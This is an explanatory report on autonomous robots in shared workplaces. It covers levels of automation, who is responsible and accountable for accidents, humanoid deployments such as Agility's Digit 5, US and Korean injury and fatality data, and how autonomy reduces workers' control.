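# Human control and accountability in workplaces shared with autonomous robots

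## What does it mean to work beside an autonomous machine?

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses its own movements, without a person commanding each one. For most of the history of industrial robotics, control was fairly simple because an engineer wrote a program, the machine repeated it, and fences kept people away while it ran. Warehouses, factories, hospitals and building sites now use autonomous robots in spaces where people also walk. This raises the related questions of how much workers can still control what happens around them and who is accountable when a robot hurts someone.

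At a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO, wheeled robots bring plastic totes to a humanoid robot called Digit, which lifts each tote onto a conveyor while fleet software coordinates the handoff. GXO says Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Nobody works right beside Digit, because the models now in service need physical barriers around them. Digit's maker, Agility Robotics, wants to remove the barriers. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* describes what the next model should do: stack goods on a pallet, pause while a worker changes the pallet, and walk down aisles where other people are working. Without a fence, the safety of the worker changing the pallet would depend on the robot detecting her and on a chain of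 people, most of whom she would never meet, having done their jobs.

### Physical autonomy and older automation

Physical autonomy is a machine's ability to choose and carry out movements without a person commanding each one. *Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues), the report of a 2023 seminar of engineers and philosophers, draws on the 2012 robot vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which requires a robot to have "a degree of autonomy". This means that it performs its tasks based on its current state and what it senses, without human intervention. A working group at the seminar concluded that this excludes software such as voice assistants, which have no moving body, and machines such as 3D printers, which follow instructions without responding to their surroundings. Read strictly, the definition would also exclude an old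 welding arm that repeats a fixed path regardless of what is in its way, although people in the trade count such an arm as a robot.

An autonomous machine chooses its path moments before it moves, using sensor readings that include the workers around it. A person who steps into an aisle changes what the robot does next, and may not know how it will respond. When a machine runs a fixed program, an engineer sets its movements weeks in advance, so workers can learn the cycle and paint a line on the floor at the edge of the machine's reach.

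Autonomy of this kind comes in degrees, and the same working group noted that present technology and rules allow only a limited degree of it. For example, a delivery robot that plans its own route does not choose its destination.

### The machines

The classic industrial robot is a caged arm. It moves heavy loads fast, and the fence keeps people safely out of its reach. An Agility executive interviewed in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* said that factories typically have a line people shouldn't cross, because automated equipment may swing round unexpectedly.

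A collaborative robot is usually an arm used in an application where people may enter its working space while it moves. The word "collaborative" describes the application more than the hardware, since even a light, slow arm becomes unsafe to stand next to when its gripper holds a blade.

Autonomous mobile robots are wheeled machines that plan their own routes through spaces they share with people. The automated guided vehicles that preceded them followed wires or tape along the floor and waited when something blocked the way. A mobile robot can drive round the obstacle, which is convenient in a warehouse but makes the robot's path harder to predict.

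A humanoid has arms and a roughly human form. Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* explains that the International Federation of Robotics, the trade body that counts robots worldwide, requires a humanoid to look human-like and operate autonomously in an environment designed for people, but does not require legs. Many humanoids do have legs and must balance actively, which complicates even an emergency stop. After someone presses the button, Digit's motors keep their power until the robot can halt without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. A fall would be serious because Digit 5 stands 1.81 metres tall and weighs 129 kilograms, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. Fisher and colleagues point out that people tend to treat machines that move by themselves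 and seem to pursue goals as social actors of a sort, and a human form encourages this.

Driverless vehicles on work sites, such as haul trucks in open-cast mines, are the heaviest of these machines. They often run in zones that people can enter only with a permit, while supervisors watch from a control room that can be hundreds of kilometres away.

### Three ways of sharing space

We cannot tell from a machine's type how a person works with it. *OSH related risks and opportunities for industrial human-robot interaction* (Heinold, Funk and colleagues, 2023), a study of occupational safety and health (OSH), uses a taxonomy with three categories.

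In coexistence, a person and a robot meet only briefly and share no task, as when a nurse walks past a transport robot in a corridor. In cooperation, they work towards a common goal through separate tasks. For example, a robot sorts parts, and a worker uses them to finish a workpiece. In collaboration, they also share the task and its sub-goals, so their actions have to fit together. A robot arm might hold a heavy workpiece in position while a worker fastens something to it. Heinold and colleagues call collaboration the most complex of the three.

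These categories describe how tasks relate and do not rank danger. A brief encounter with a 129-kilogram humanoid may carry more risk than a whole shift with a light arm. The terms can also be misleading, since many robots called "collaborative" only cooperate or coexist with the people near them.

### Levels of automation

How much a machine does for itself is separate from how closely people work with it. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the usual way of describing a machine's autonomy. It divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A machine can take over each function to a different degree. For decisions, the paper uses a scale of ten levels. At level one, the person gets no help. At level five, the machine proposes a course of action and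 carries it out if the person approves. At level six, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level seven, it acts first and informs the person afterwards. At level ten, it decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

In this model, the caged welding arm carries out actions and does almost nothing else, because an engineer gathered the information and made the decisions long before. A humanoid under remote control collects camera images and moves its limbs, but a person elsewhere interprets the images and decides what to do, so the robot is less autonomous than it looks. Digit 5, as Agility describes it, would perform all four functions when it meets someone in an aisle. Its sensors detect a shape, its software classifies the shape as a person and not a pillar, it selects a response (steering round, stopping or sitting down), and its motors carry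 out the response. However, people decide which totes it moves and where by defining the workflow in the fleet software. A single "level of autonomy" for a whole robot therefore leaves out most of what a worker would want to know.

Dividing functions between people and machines is called function allocation. Heinold and colleagues note that this division used to be static but is becoming more dynamic as robots grow more flexible, so a worker's share of the decisions can change during a shift. In a talk that Fisher and colleagues summarise, the roboticist Michael Milford expects only some deployments to be unsupervised and most robots to work with people who must sometimes take over. Such robots must be able to detect when their own estimates are unreliable, and he argues that a slightly less accurate machine that can do this will often be the better one.

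The "human" on the model's ten-level scale is the person using the system, which is an important limitation on a shared floor. Someone walking past receives no proposal to approve and has no time to veto one. A mobile robot can therefore operate at level six for the worker who runs it and, in effect, at level ten for everyone else in the aisle.

### The people involved

At least seven parties can have a hand in what a robot does at work, or feel its effects:

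- The manufacturer designs and builds the machine, and so fixes what it can sense, how hard it can push and how quickly it can halt.
- The software supplier provides code for perception, planning or fleet control, and may alter it after delivery. For Digit 5, the chip company Nvidia will supply the onboard computer and some of the models that go into detecting people, Agility Robotics announced in October 2026.
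- The integrator builds the robot into a particular workplace application, and chooses such things as the gripper, the speed limits and the zones.
- The employer decides to bring the robot in, sets the pace of work around it, trains the staff and keeps the floor in order.
- The operator is the worker assigned to run or supervise the robot.
- The bystander worker shares the space but has no assigned role in running the robot.
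- The remote supervisor watches robots through a screen, often many at once, and restarts them or takes over the controls when they get stuck.

One firm can fill several of these roles. GXO rents Digit from Agility as a service that includes Agility's fleet software, so the manufacturer remains involved in daily operations after delivery. This rental model is spreading, and according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, it is already the dominant business model for professional service robots in the United States.

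### One accident, six questions

Fisher and colleagues complain that the word "responsibility" is ambiguous in both philosophy and law, and that debates about robots rarely reflect this. An invented example of a minor accident helps to separate its meanings.

A mobile robot is carrying totes through a warehouse at 1.5 metres per second. A minute earlier, its sensors registered an obstacle and its own safety system halted it, which is called a protective stop. In an emergency stop, a person halts the machine. The remote supervisor checked the camera, saw an empty aisle and restarted the robot. At the end of the aisle, a colleague has stacked pallets that block the scanner's view round the corner. The operator is thirty metres away, next to an emergency stop button, when a packer steps out from behind the pallets, one metre from the robot. It brakes too late and bruises her ankle.

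Control is the ability to bring about, change or stop what a machine does in time for it to matter. The operator had a button but no control, because at that speed the robot covers a metre in about two thirds of a second, and nobody can notice, understand and press the button in that time. The integrator, who set the speed limit months before, had a good deal of control, and so did whoever chose to let pallets stand at that corner.

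Human agency is a person's ability to form aims, act on them and affect the outcome. At work, it covers the pace and manner of one's own job as well as control over the machine. Suppose that after the accident the employer orders packers to wait at every corner until the robots have passed. Injuries may well fall, but the packer has less agency because her pace now depends on the robots' schedule.

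Causal responsibility is the least demanding of the concepts because it requires only a contribution to the outcome. The robot, the pallets, the speed limit, the restart and the packer's own step all contributed. A stack of pallets can be causally responsible for a bruise, even though nobody would blame the pallets.

Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of blame or praise. Roughly, it requires that a person knew or should have known what might happen and could have acted otherwise. The colleague who stacked the pallets may not have known that the robot needed a clear corner. The supervisor restarted the machine because a camera image correctly showed an empty aisle. If everyone has an excuse this good, the case begins to look like what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm for which someone seemingly ought to answer, but no one fairly can. The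 opposite danger is that the company may blame the supervisor simply because hers was the last human action in the log. Madeleine Elish, a researcher on technology and society, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control.

Accountability is the duty to explain what happened to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences. Even if the site manager was on holiday and blameless, she will still have to account for the accident to her superiors and perhaps to an inspector. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or be penalized for it. It can fall on a party that did nothing wrong, as when an employer's insurance pays for the packer's treatment without anyone proving fault.

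One party may have the most control over a robot, another may deserve the blame, a third may have to explain what happened, and a fourth may have to pay. This could also happen with a fenced robot running a fixed program, but autonomy and a longer chain of suppliers create more ways for it to happen.

### Deployment in late 2026

Factories had five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, and installed over 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. China accounted for 59 per cent of the new installations. These totals include both robots behind fences and robots that people work next to, so they don't show how many robots share a workspace with people. In 2023, Heinold and colleagues wrote that the percentage of companies using robots capable of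 safe interaction with people was still comparatively low.

Sales of transport and logistics robots are a better sign of how many workers meet a moving machine. The International Federation of Robotics reported in September 2026 that suppliers sold 117,500 of them for professional use in 2025, up 21 per cent. The federation counted sales from a sample of 238 suppliers and does not project the figure to the whole industry, so the true number is probably higher. Most people who work beside an autonomous machine today very likely work beside a wheeled one.

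Humanoids attract far more attention than their numbers justify. Companies sold about 7,000 in 2025, fewer than one for every eighty industrial robots installed. The International Federation of Robotics describes these as machines intended for commercial and professional use beyond research and entertainment. But its secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that many were not doing productive work and that their buyers were research institutions or companies using them to generate training data for AI models. She said carmakers' pilots involve single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots per plant. According to the federation, most current applications are specialised and often need a human teleoperator. Bank of America nonetheless forecasts shipments of 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030.

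Chea (2026), in *Optimus joins Tesla's line, but Atlas can't even cross Hyundai's plant*, reports that the Figure 02 robot spent eleven months in a pilot at BMW's plant in South Carolina, where it handled 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours of operation. Tesla is testing its own robot, Optimus, in Texas, Mercedes-Benz is testing Apollo in Hungary, and Hyundai plans to put Atlas into its Georgia plant from 2028.

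Digit 5, which Agility Robotics unveiled on 15 September 2026, is the clearest attempt so far to let a humanoid robot work without barriers around it. *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, published by the company, describes a robot that monitors continuously for people, signals its intended movements with lights and sounds, and has an independent safety controller that triggers a response when someone comes too close. Removing the barriers also has a commercial purpose. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, said that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass walls. According to the same article, humanoids with legs are less predictable and riskier near people than similar machines on wheels.

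Agility also reports nine customer sites and more than 65,000 hours of operation. Even if these company figures are accurate, the hours are little evidence of safety around people, because the robots that worked them were earlier models that had to stay behind barriers. The record is also short. US safety regulators express injury rates per 200,000 hours worked, which is what a hundred full-time employees work in a year, and Agility's whole fleet has run for about a third of that. The company also says that Digit was the first humanoid to pass an independent field evaluation against workplace safety standards on a customer's production line, but that evaluation predates Digit 5.

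Sales figures give another measure of scale. *Производитель гуманоидных роботов Agility Robotics выходит на Nasdaq* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, draws on filings with the US securities regulator by Agility Robotics, which makes humanoid robots. Agility's revenue in 2025 was 1.8 million dollars, more than half of it from five robots bought by one of its investors. It also has orders worth over 300 million dollars, including one customer's order for more than 1,000 robots. These orders depend on Agility delivering the robots on time and to the promised specifications.

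Agility listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 5 November 2026, but Digit 5 has yet to start work for customers. They will get early access in the first half of 2027, with general availability planned for the end of that year, according to Agility Robotics (2026). Two more GXO warehouses, in North Carolina and Tennessee, will begin in early 2027 with Digit 4, the model that needs barriers. No independent party has yet confirmed that Digit 5 can safely share an aisle with workers, as final safety certification by an outside body is still to come. The international standard for robots of this kind, ISO 25785-1, is also unfinished. It was in committee review when Agility launched Digit 5 and must then go to a vote of member countries. Agility is helping to write the standard, as manufacturers commonly do, and few others know these machines as well.

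## How do robots injure people at work?

Most recorded robot-related deaths in the United States involved fixed industrial robots, and the worker had often entered the robot's space to repair, clean or adjust something. The best figures come from the United States and South Korea, where researchers have searched death registers, employers' reports and compensation claims for accidents involving robots. Most of the robots in these records did not choose their own path, so the figures are a better guide to how people get hurt around older robots than to how safe newer ones are.

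### Deaths

In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) of the US government's National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) looked for deaths involving robots in a national register, which compiles each workplace death from several documents, such as death certificates and government reports. The register had no separate code for robots, and there is no agreed definition of a robot. He therefore searched the short description of each death for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read the matches to confirm that a robot had played a part. A death counted whether a robot arm struck the person or the person fell from a height while servicing a robot.

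One study found 41 deaths involving robots over 26 years, 32 of them in manufacturing. Stationary robots accounted for 34 deaths and mobile robots for seven. In 32 cases, the robot hit the worker while moving under its own power. At least 24 cases involved maintenance, and the true number may be higher because many of the descriptions give little detail. At least 12 of these workers were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

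Each five- or six-year period had seven to nine deaths, even though robots became far more common. The average robot may have become safer, but the numbers are small and nobody knows how many hours people spent near the machines. The share of deaths involving maintenance rose from 42 per cent in the first half of the full period to 73 per cent in the second. Better records could explain much of that rise, since the register allowed longer descriptions from 2011.

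The total also depends heavily on the counting method. In 2017, NIOSH put the number of robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015 at 61, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017). That is 20 more than Layne found over a period two years longer. Layne thinks his search missed some deaths, and he names "AMR" (autonomous mobile robot) as a term he could have added.

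Keyword searches can also overcount robot injuries. In the public accident database of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the first twenty entries under "robot" in *Accident Search Results* run from January 2019 to February 2024. They include nine deaths, one of which was from natural causes.

### Injuries

The main US source on serious injuries is the reports that employers must send to OSHA when a worker is admitted to hospital, has an amputation or loses an eye. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 accidents with industrial robots in these reports for 2015 to 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and caused 66 injuries, most often lost fingers and broken bones in the head or torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and caused 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet.

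Mobile robots were involved in 30 per cent of these accidents, compared with 17 per cent of the deaths that Layne counted. This may be because more mobile robots were in use in the later period, or because they are more likely to break a foot than to kill, but the two studies don't show which.

Sanders and colleagues also coded what the reports said about workers' tasks and the events leading up to each accident, but found that the reports needed more structure and detail. They recommend guards and collision-avoidance systems that detect individual hands and feet. A system that recognises a whole person in an aisle may still miss a hand reaching past a guard.

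Less serious injuries appear in insurance claims. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched the records of Ohio's state insurer, which covers about two thirds of the state's workers. Three reviewers read each of 2,399 possible cases and kept 1,076. In 85 per cent of these, the worker needed only medical treatment or was off work for a week at most. Fixed robots accounted for 87 per cent of the claims and mobile robots for 6 per cent. The type of robot was unclear in the rest.

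Contact with objects or equipment caused 58 per cent of the robot-related injuries in this study. Overexertion, which includes lifting robot parts and making repetitive movements while loading a machine, caused another 21 per cent, and falls, slips and trips caused 11 per cent. The study also counted injuries that did not involve a moving robot, and in almost a fifth of all claims the robot had no power.

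The paper classes 76 per cent of the claims as involving collaborative applications, but this does not show that collaborative robots caused most of the injuries. The category covers assembly, material handling and welding, and the data begin in 2001, when very few collaborative robots existed. The reviewers also had only descriptions of one to three sentences, and for more than half of the claims they could not tell whether the robot was in a cage.

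Claims fell by 51 per cent over the twenty years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have contributed, which is plausible. But they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers, and the data exclude most very large employers because they insure themselves.

### Repairs, cleaning and set-up

A fence works well during normal production because nobody has much reason to cross it. When a part jams or a sensor gets dirty, someone has to go in. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 accidents in which robots injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. Maintenance accounted for 43 per cent of them, and installation or preparation for 11 per cent. The other 46 per cent happened while the robot was in operation, but the paper describes the workers' tasks in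 these cases as abnormal too, such as checking the condition of products or removing debris without properly stopping the machine.

Lee and colleagues give unsafe behaviour, such as entering a dangerous area, as the direct cause of 237 of the accidents. That category describes the last step before the injury, but not whether the worker had a safer way to clear the jam or how much production the employer would have lost by stopping the line.

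The usual protection during repairs is lockout. Before going in, the worker cuts the machine's power and puts a padlock on the switch so that nobody can turn it back on. Without lockout, a robot that looks switched off may only be waiting for a signal, which can come from several places.

A robot can injure a worker when a colleague restarts it without knowing that someone is inside its enclosure. On 2 December 2024, an 18-year-old entered a robot enclosure to clean a sensor, and the entrance sensors stopped the robot as they should. A co-worker who didn't know he was inside then reset the machine from the control panel, and the robot killed him, according to SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*. An interlock stops a robot when someone opens the gate, but it does not necessarily detect that the person is still inside.

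Workers can also start a robot themselves during maintenance. In 1994, a worker at a US wheel manufacturer was adjusting a machine for a different wheel size while holding the robot's controls. He apparently activated the robot as he bent over to check the settings, and it crushed him against a wheel, according to OSHA's *Employee crushed to death by activated robot*. Michigan State University describes the death of a worker who was cleaning sensors between a robot and an open press. The gate had no interlock of its own, and when the worker moved a sensor connector, the robot arm started forward and pushed the worker into the press.

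Sometimes a robot injures someone who is working on a different robot. In a Michigan welding department, a woman had entered a robot's cell to make minor adjustments when a robot from a neighbouring cell crushed her head, according to another summary from Michigan State University. Switching off only the robot she was adjusting would not have protected her.

Having supervisors present does not always prevent injuries. At an Alabama car-parts plant in 2016, a sensor fault stopped a machine, and several employees entered the cell to deal with it. OSHRC's *Decision and Order*, a ruling from the US commission that hears disputes over safety penalties, records that two supervisors were among them. A robot arm started unexpectedly and fatally injured a 20-year-old operator who had worked there for about three months. Unfamiliarity with the site may be a wider problem, since 98 of the Ohio claims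 came from agency workers placed in manufacturing.

Training may also leave out the hazard that injures a worker. In 1984, a die-casting operator crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor, and the back end of the robot crushed him. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts that he had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier but apparently thought that side was safe. Investigators recommended replacing the rail with a fence that had interlocked gates. CDC's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* also warns that steel posts, which limit how far an arm can swing, can create a gap where the robot may trap a person.

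### Who could have stopped the robot?

Accident reports usually describe what the injured worker did. To judge how much control people had, we also need to know who else could have stopped the machine and what they understood about it.

In 1981, Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, went to fix a robot arm that stood behind a safety fence. Unhooking the fence would have cut the robot's power, but Urada climbed over it instead. He then accidentally activated the robot while it was in manual mode, and the arm crushed him. According to Posch, his colleagues were unfamiliar with the controls and did not know that opening the fence would switch the robot off. They could only watch until someone managed to cut the power.

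Urada could have prevented the accident by opening the fence, and Posch, who relies on press reports, doesn't say why he didn't. Once the arm moved, only his colleagues could have stopped it, but they had no real control because they didn't know that opening the fence would stop it. Even a quick stop might not have saved him, because cutting the power doesn't necessarily move an arm off the person underneath. In the Michigan press accident, an employee told police that backing the robot away manually required a code.

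The second accident happened on 29 March 2018. A 63-year-old employee entered a cell with three robots to adjust a faulty sensor, then asked the operator to restart the equipment to check the repair. The employee watched two complete cycles without incident, but stepped into one robot's area during the third. The robot came down and pushed the employee's head onto a jig, a fixture that holds parts in place, and a probe on the jig pierced the skull. This account is from The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents that draws on OSHA's record.

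Unlike the 18-year-old who died in 2024, this employee knew the robots were running and had asked for them to be run. The operator, who was presumably near the controls, knew that someone was watching the test. The record does not show whether the operator could see the employee step forward or had time to react. Lockout could not have solved this problem because nobody can check a robot's movements with the power off. The employee needed a place to watch from outside the robots' reach.

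A machine with sensors can restart without a human command. At a water bottling company in 2015, the sensors on a driverless, laser-guided forklift detected an object in its path and set off an alarm. Investigators believe that a 45-year-old dock coordinator tried to remove a piece of plastic from the forks without pressing the emergency stop. He was probably bending or kneeling beneath the raised forks, outside the sensors' view. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift restarted automatically, and the forks came down and crushed him, according to CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*.

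The vehicle had made a protective stop, which ended as soon as the path looked clear. The coordinator could have kept it still with an emergency stop, but he may not have known that he needed to. The two kinds of stop look the same to someone standing next to the vehicle.

Faulty detection may also have caused a death in South Korea in November 2023, when a robot reportedly failed to distinguish a worker from a box. If so, the robot handled him as it was programmed to handle a box. He could not have seen how the robot had classified him, and an emergency stop would have helped only if he or someone nearby could reach it before the arm reached him. But this explanation rests on press reports, and misclassification would be only part of the cause, because it would not explain why the robot could run with a person within its reach.

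### What the accident record leaves out

Layne thought that most of the deaths he found involved traditional industrial robots. Unlike those robots, autonomous mobile robots have no fixed path or fence, but they can detect people, which traditional robots usually cannot. We therefore can't tell from these deaths whether the newer robots are more or less dangerous.

An injury count is a poor measure of risk without exposure hours, the time people spent near robots. Suppose robots injure 20 workers in a year. If people spent 100,000 hours near robots that year, the rate is 40 injuries per 200,000 hours, which would be very high. If they spent 100 million hours, the rate is 0.04. None of these studies had the exposure hours needed to calculate a rate.

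Many injuries are also missing from these datasets. The packer's bruised ankle in the invented warehouse accident would not appear in Layne's count, or in Sanders and colleagues' unless she was admitted to hospital. It would appear in data like Ohio's only if she filed a claim, and Suresh and colleagues note that some workers don't file because they fear retaliation or don't understand the system. If the robot had stopped a centimetre short of her, none of these datasets would have recorded it. This is a serious gap because a run of near misses at the same corner could warn an employer before anyone got hurt.

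Even deaths can be overlooked. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, described the 1984 die-casting death as the first publicly documented one in the United States, although a robot had killed Robert Williams at a Ford plant in Michigan in 1979.

Accident counts also leave out the injuries that robots prevent by taking over dangerous work. EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* reports on a study that compared US workplaces between 2005 and 2011. An increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers. Robots can therefore cause some accidents and still make a workplace safer overall. However, the finding may not hold for newer robots or for warehouses, where researchers have studied whether robots increase injuries by raising the pace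 of work. The average may also hide new risks for the people who maintain the robots.

These studies offer almost no evidence about injuries from humanoids. Layne's data end in 2017, the Ohio claims in 2020 and the severe injury reports in 2022, all well before the humanoid sales of 2025. None of the three studies reports humanoids as a separate category, so an update using the same methods could still miss them. Viral videos of humanoids hitting people at shows or in restaurants are a poor substitute. A short clip rarely shows whether the robot was acting autonomously or under remote control, and it doesn't show how many hours similar robots have worked without hurting anyone.

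## How does a machine's autonomy reduce the control of the people around it?

People beside an autonomous machine can lose control over it because they have too little time to react, can't predict its next move, or are unready to take over after long spells of watching. They can also lose control because someone far away has already made the important decisions. Robots can reduce people's control over their own jobs, too, by setting the pace and leaving them less to decide. Some of this loss of control comes with autonomy itself, and some depends on how employers use the machines.

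### Reaction time

While a person is reacting, a robot covers a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the person's reaction time.

Marc Green's *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (2000), a review of braking studies, put the typical reaction time at about 0.7 seconds for drivers who expect to brake and about 1.5 seconds for drivers surprised by something in their path. A mobile robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel about one metre in 0.7 seconds and 2.25 metres in 1.5 seconds. Drivers are a closer comparison for warehouse workers than people in laboratory tests, who wait to press a key when an expected light comes on. Those people take about a quarter of a second, in which the robot would travel less than 40 centimetres. Even the drivers' times are optimistic for a worker, because a driver's foot is already near the brake, whereas an emergency stop may be on a wall several steps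 away.

The worker is usually moving too. If she walks towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second, the gap between them closes at 2.9 metres per second, so a robot that comes into view three metres away reaches her in about one second. Engineers also include the robot's braking distance when they calculate safe distances.

When no fence separates people from a robot, sensors connected to a safety controller can usually react to a close approach much faster than a person can. This protects workers, but it also means that the robot's own safety system may be the only thing that can stop it in time. An emergency stop is still useful when trouble develops slowly, or when a robot has trapped someone and might move again.

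A worker can often step aside faster than they can find a stop button. But to step aside safely, they have to know which way the robot will go.

### Predicting the next move

A mobile robot's planner typically scores each possible route on factors such as its length and the obstacles along it, then picks the route with the lowest score. When two routes score almost the same, moving a pallet by a few centimetres can switch the robot's route from one side of the aisle to the other. Even if the planner always gives the same output for the same inputs, the inputs rarely repeat on a busy floor. A worker can therefore see the robot pass on a different side from yesterday, even though the aisle looks the same.

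Learned policies are even harder to predict. A learned policy is software that turns camera images and other sensor readings into movements. Developers train it on examples or by trial and error instead of writing a rule for each situation. They can test it in many scenes, but they can't list in advance what it will do in all of them. Some policies also pick each movement at random from a range of likely ones, so they can move differently even in identical scenes.

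People protect themselves largely by habit, and habits can become dangerous beside an autonomous robot. If a robot has passed a worker on the left two hundred times, she may step to the right without looking, even though the robot may come from the right the next time.

A robot can be predictable without a fence. *Boundary Crossings* (2019), a study of three companies in the car industry, quotes a team leader at a Michigan car-parts maker who called her firm's collaborative robots "reliable and predictable", although one worked so fast that she had to keep an eye on it. The robots work at set stations and run programs that her colleagues start and change, so she can learn their movements much as earlier workers learned those of a caged robot arm.

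Mobile robots are harder for the workers around them to predict. Fortune (2019) described an Amazon employee who could hear the robots around her but could not see them coming. She wore a belt that made the nearest robots halt and others slow down or change their routes. The belt gave her some control without requiring her to predict the robots' movements, if it worked and the robots received its signal.

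There is less evidence on how unpredictability affects people over months of work. *Unfulfilled* (Kowalski, 2025), a study of warehouse jobs, cites earlier research in which stress grew when people could not understand a robot's decisions and so could not predict its next move. Heinold and colleagues add that people may see a robot as unreliable if they cannot follow its reasoning, but that too much information can make it hard to pick out what matters.

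### Watching and taking over

An employer may respond to these problems by assigning someone to watch the robot and take over if necessary. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this often works badly in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper that draws mainly on industrial process control. Designers may see the operator as unreliable and try to automate as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and must also check that the system is working properly.

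People are bad at this kind of checking. Bainbridge cited research on vigilance which found that even highly motivated people can't keep paying attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Designers can add an alarm to tell the operator when to look, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. The task itself is also odd, because a company installs automatic control that does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well.

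Skills fade too, so an operator who once ran a process smoothly may overcorrect after months of only watching it. Operators also lose track of the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive a quarter of an hour or more before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who takes over in response to an alarm doesn't have that time.

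These weaknesses are most harmful in an emergency. An operator usually has to take over because something unusual has happened. Handling it takes more skill than normal running, but by then the operator has had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. She also warned that later supervisors of an automated process can't rely, as the first ones could, on skills learned by running it manually.

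Bainbridge's argument applies to anyone whose main job is to wait for a machine to fail, such as the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. It applies less well to remote supervisors in warehouses, who may have too much to do. Suppose a supervisor looks after 20 robots, and each gets stuck three times an hour and needs a minute of her attention each time. That fills the whole hour, so whenever two robots stop together, one has to wait or she has to rush. If each robot got stuck only once a month, she would have about one problem per working day and would spend the rest of her shift watching. More reliable robots would therefore replace overload with the boredom Bainbridge described.

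Robots can also change what workers need to learn. At the US online retailer that Kowalski studied, which he calls Sigma, an employee who developed training materials said that pickers, who collect the items customers have ordered, could start working with robots after an hour of instruction. The older methods took several weeks to learn, partly because pickers had to know where things were. From Bainbridge's argument, we would expect pickers who had never learned the layout to struggle to do the job by hand if the robots broke down, but Kowalski did not test this.

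### Decisions made elsewhere

When a plant has its own programmers, a worker who dislikes how a machine behaves can talk to the person who set it up. With a fleet of autonomous robots, that may be impossible, because fleet software assigns the jobs, a remote supervisor restarts stopped robots, and a supplier can change how the whole fleet drives with an overnight update. For example, if an update makes the robots prefer a different aisle when the main one is busy, they will look the same the next morning, but a packer's knowledge of which aisles are quiet will be out of date, and she may not have been told about the change.

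Distance also limits what decision-makers can know. A remote supervisor sees what the cameras show, but she may not hear a colleague shout a warning or know that someone always takes a short cut through that aisle at lunchtime. The packer knows these things but can't steer the robot.

At Sigma, the robots choose the route and do the hauling. Workers can start and stop the robot beside them, but they have to wait for it before beginning the next task. The robots also show them their productivity in real time. Kowalski notes that warehouse robots can monitor errors and alert workers to mistakes that could lead to counselling for poor performance. Workers may therefore learn very little about how a robot makes its decisions, even though it can give their employer a great deal of information about their performance. Even Sigma's local managers had limited influence. Senior leaders decided where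 to use robots and at first did little to involve the teams running the warehouses.

A company can keep more of these decisions on the shop floor. *Boundary Crossings* describes a powertrain-parts maker with fewer than 100 employees, called Duo in the study, that wanted to avoid depending on outside integrators. Integrators usually write the code that links a robot to its tools and parts, so they end up controlling the process. Duo's lead manufacturing engineer had no robotics experience, but he learned to program collaborative robots and then trained the production and maintenance teams. They are now in charge of the process and of future installations. When the work changes, they unplug a robot, move it and reprogram it.

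This approach suits a robot arm whose program its users can read and change. It would be much harder to give a production team the same control over a learned policy, because no single line of code makes the robot turn left.

### Does working with a robot make people feel less in control?

Psychologists call the feeling of causing an outcome the sense of agency. They can measure it by asking people how much control they felt, or how much time seemed to pass between their action and its effect. People tend to judge this interval as shorter when they acted voluntarily, an effect called intentional binding. Researchers take a longer perceived interval as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

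Bruno Berberian and colleagues used both measures in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012). Their participants supervised a simulated aircraft with the autopilot at different settings. Intentional binding weakened as the autopilot did more of the work, and its strength was related to how much control participants said they had.

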